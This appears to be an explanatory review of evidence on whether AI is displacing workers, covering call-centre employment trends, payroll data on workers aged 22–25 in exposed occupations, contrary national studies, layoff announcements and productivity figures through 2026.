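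Occupations exposed to AI can lose jobs for other reasons. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, eight months after US interest rates began to rise. Technology firms were also ending a pandemic hiring boom, and remote work had made it easier to move office jobs abroad.

Comparing workers of different ages removes some of these influences. If higher interest rates reduce demand for accountants, employment should fall among experienced accountants as well as beginners, so a fall among beginners alone needs another explanation. Economists also compare workers in different jobs within a firm. A bank in trouble hires fewer analysts and fewer security guards, so comparing the two groups in the same month removes the effect of the bank's troubles. Neither method is perfect. For example, a general hiring slowdown hurts beginners most because more of them are looking for a job.

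The choice of data also affects the results. The 2026 revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms whose payroll ADP handled from January 2021 to June 2026. Payroll records are accurate and cover many people, but these firms are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Government surveys represent the whole country, but a month's sample may include only a handful of 23-year-old bookkeepers.

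### Call centres

Call centres are the clearest case of falling employment in work that AI can do. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show headcount lower than a year earlier, and the latest of these falls was the steepest.

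Few of the workers who leave move into better jobs. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success (helping clients get more out of a product) or software and data, where median pay rose by 7–13%. Half took other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

In the Philippines, however, the industry is still growing. Employment in contact centres and business process management rose by about 60,000, or 3.7%, to 1.68 million in 2025, according to trade association figures reported in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Both counts can be right, because the Philippine figure covers one country and includes back-office work, and a job that moves from Ohio to Manila adds to Philippine employment without changing the world total.

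Offshoring moves jobs between countries, so it can't alone explain why the worldwide number of call-centre jobs fell. It also can't easily explain what happened in middle-income countries, where many of the offshored jobs would go. Revelio found that call-centre employment there used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's launch it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing. AI is a plausible cause, but the evidence is mainly the timing, and customers may also be doing more for themselves on apps and websites.

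AI could even help some countries attract more of this work. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that easier translation helps companies trade labour across borders. Philippine hiring could also slow regardless of AI, because American politicians have proposed measures to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad.

Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* puts US customer-service job advertisements at roughly 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while advertisements for all jobs remain above theirs. Yet most customer-service leaders had not cut staff because of AI by October 2025. Gartner's *Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025), a survey of 321 of them that month, found that 55% had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. Some of those firms might have hired more people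 without AI.

The number of call-centre jobs worldwide is falling by about 2% a year, which is small considering how much firms could save. *Where will call center workers go*, a LessWrong post, estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with an AI agent. It argues that firms haven't automated more because the technology isn't good enough yet and customers prefer people. If so, unreliability is still protecting most call-centre jobs, but the decline is getting steeper, which suggests that this protection is weakening.

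### Young workers in exposed jobs

The first version of the payroll study, from August 2025, found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The November 2025 version put the decline at 16%, and the August 2026 revision at 19%.

These three figures exaggerate how fast the gap has grown, because the first two adjust for shocks to individual firms and the third is a simple comparison. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers each group started with, the more exposed group had 89 by June 2026, 19% fewer than the other group's 110. By the same measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

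Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The gap comes from reduced hiring, where Narayanan and Kapoor expected any effect of AI to appear.

Young people's employment also seems to depend on how AI is used. It fell most in occupations where people mainly ask Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly ask it for help. Base pay changed little in comparison, but the data leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many occupations exposed to AI.

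The next table shows how the gap between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed fifth changes when the economists account for other differences between occupations. It uses firms that have been in the data since 2018.

| What the estimate accounts for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
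| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half, and what remains could be due to chance. The data are not enough to distinguish between two explanations. Graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimates are closer to the truth. Or AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that degrees teach, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimates.

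The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains part of the longer decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

Other researchers dispute AI's role. Lambert and Schindler analyzed online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied that method to the payroll data as closely as they could and still found a decline linked to AI exposure. Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brookings' research review, *Research on AI and the labor market*,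 describes claims of harm to particular groups of workers as premature.

A comparison with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, gives a better idea of how widely the finding applies. The figures are again gaps between the most and least exposed fifths, this time for 2022 to 2024.

| Industry | ADP payroll | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
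| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The two sources' results are very similar for professional, information and financial services. They differ for schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows faster growth in the exposed jobs. Part of that may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey. The payroll result is therefore fairly solid for white-collar industries, but the 19% figure can't be assumed to hold for the whole economy. Tucker found the same general pattern by age and industry in a Census Bureau working paper that used government employment records.

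### Studies that find no broad disruption

The Budget Lab at Yale University has looked for signs that AI is changing the whole labour market. Its first study covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and found that the mix of occupations stayed mostly stable, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarises. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise either.

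In its update of 14 October 2026, the lab again found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This is consistent with the payroll study, because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be at most about 1.2% of the total (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). A study of the whole labour market could easily miss a change of that size.

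*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks for an effect among recent graduates, where it should be easier to see, using the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

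A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst and is working in a café counts as employed, so this result does not contradict the payroll study either. It suggests that most graduates whom firms didn't hire for exposed jobs found something else to do. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work, which supports the rival explanation.

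Studies disagree about whether AI has affected pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay. If Edlich and Slok are right, job counts will miss some of AI's effect on workers.

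Executives in a Federal Reserve survey also reported small near-term effects on employment overall, with larger reductions at larger firms (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*). ADP's sample over-represents large firms, which may be one reason its gap is wider than the national survey's.

Federal Reserve economists came to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which draws mostly on evidence available by June. They called the labour-market effects "small and somewhat mixed", with some impact on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the transition to lie ahead.

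### Programmers, translators and freelancers

Young software developers are among the workers whose employment has fallen substantially in the payroll data. AI is a likely contributor, since programmers use agents more than most workers do, but two other changes affected the same jobs at about the same time. The technology hiring boom ended, and from 2022 American firms could no longer deduct software development costs in full in the year they incurred them. These changes can't explain the wider pattern among young workers, because the estimated gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out all computer occupations.

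After ChatGPT's launch, pay for developers aged 22–25 rose somewhat faster than pay for older developers, although the difference later shrank. Demand for beginners may have been stronger than the job numbers suggest, or firms may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise average pay even if no one's pay increased.

Payroll data cannot show whether translators and freelancers are losing work to AI. The ADP study covers employees, and many translators are self-employed. If a translator loses half her commissions, no payroll record shows a job loss. The same is true when a ride-hailing driver loses passengers to robotaxis.

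Machine translation also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%, according to research that Fortune describes. Few sellers would have hired a translator for their listings. The number of words that AI translates is therefore a poor guide to how much work translators have lost.

Records of commissions and earnings from platforms such as Upwork would be more useful. Early agents on the Remote Labor Index did comparatively well at making logos and sound effects. If the quality of AI's work determines which freelancers lose income, those who make logos and sound effects should have lost more income than 3D animators.

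### What layoff announcements are worth

American employers announced more than 150,000 job cuts in October 2025, the most for any October in over two decades, and blamed AI for some of them. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) cautions that it was too soon to tell how much AI had contributed.

Blaming layoffs on AI can make a company look modern and keep its managers from looking careless for having hired too many people. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, called AI an excuse for layoffs at large technology companies when 冯 (2026) interviewed him for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article on the Chinese news site Yicai. An executive at one company that had cited AI told Mihov that the company was really "right-sizing" after hiring too many people around the time of the pandemic.

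Announcements can also understate AI's effect, because companies seldom announce that they have left posts empty. TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* reports that in August 2025 surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, only 1% of service firms using AI reported layoffs over the previous six months, while 12% had hired fewer workers and 11% had hired more because of AI. These figures suggest that AI affects employment mostly through hiring, and that increases at some firms offset much of the reduction at others.

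Even an honest announcement may reflect what a company expects of AI, not what AI can already do. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) points out that firms may change their hiring plans before they deploy any AI tools.

Unemployment insurance claims are better evidence because they record people who lost jobs. In California claims, Hyman and colleagues found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed occupations. The payroll study, however, found no increase in departures, so the California analysis is worth repeating in other states.

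### What productivity can reveal

If firms were producing the same output with far fewer people, output per hour would be rising fast. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

In July, Furman told Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. Productivity had grown by 2.1% a year since then, or about 14% altogether, so AI would account for roughly one-thirtieth of that growth. If AI had let firms produce the same output with 5% fewer hours of work, productivity would be about 5% higher, ten times Furman's estimate. This is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but it doesn't rule out the loss of 1% of jobs, especially if those workers found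 less productive work elsewhere.

The AI boom also creates jobs, which makes total employment harder to interpret. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimates that data-centre construction and the accompanying rise in share prices have together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. This effect could be offsetting a small number of jobs lost to AI. If the boom ended, unemployment could rise even if AI had stopped replacing workers.

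### Whether jobs fall where AI is most reliable

Current data cannot show whether jobs are disappearing fastest where AI is most reliable, because exposure scores measure which tasks AI could do or how often people use it for them, not how often it gets them right. If lawyers asked Claude for a draft contract every day and corrected every draft, their occupation would still count as heavily exposed.

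The closest evidence available is that young people's employment fell most where people ask Claude to do whole tasks. People probably hand over a task more readily when the results are usually good. But they may also do so because mistakes do little harm, as in the first draft of an advertisement, and a firm can pass the cost test in either case.

Researchers could settle the question by measuring AI's error rates on ordinary work in, say, 50 occupations and comparing them with payroll records for the same occupations. They would need to update both regularly. The latest payroll data end in June 2026, before the autumn's models appeared, and firms may take months to adjust their hiring to a new model.

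### What a hiring recovery would reveal

A stronger labour market would help test whether AI is hurting beginners, because a general shortage of new jobs hurts them whatever AI does. In February, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that job creation had been near zero over the previous year. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Berger (2026) saw mounting evidence by late September that a recovery had regained momentum.

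If hiring recovers for most young people but keeps falling in occupations exposed to AI, a weak economy will no longer be a good explanation for the decline. The case that AI is responsible would be stronger still if experienced workers in those occupations also began losing their jobs, and if the pattern appeared as clearly in national surveys as in ADP's records. A fall in Philippine call-centre employment would add to the evidence, unless American restrictions on offshoring had caused it.

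The case for near-term displacement would lose its best labour-market evidence if the 19% gap narrowed during the recovery while firms' use of AI kept growing. The case would weaken further if call-centre employment levelled off even as bots got better at resolving calls.
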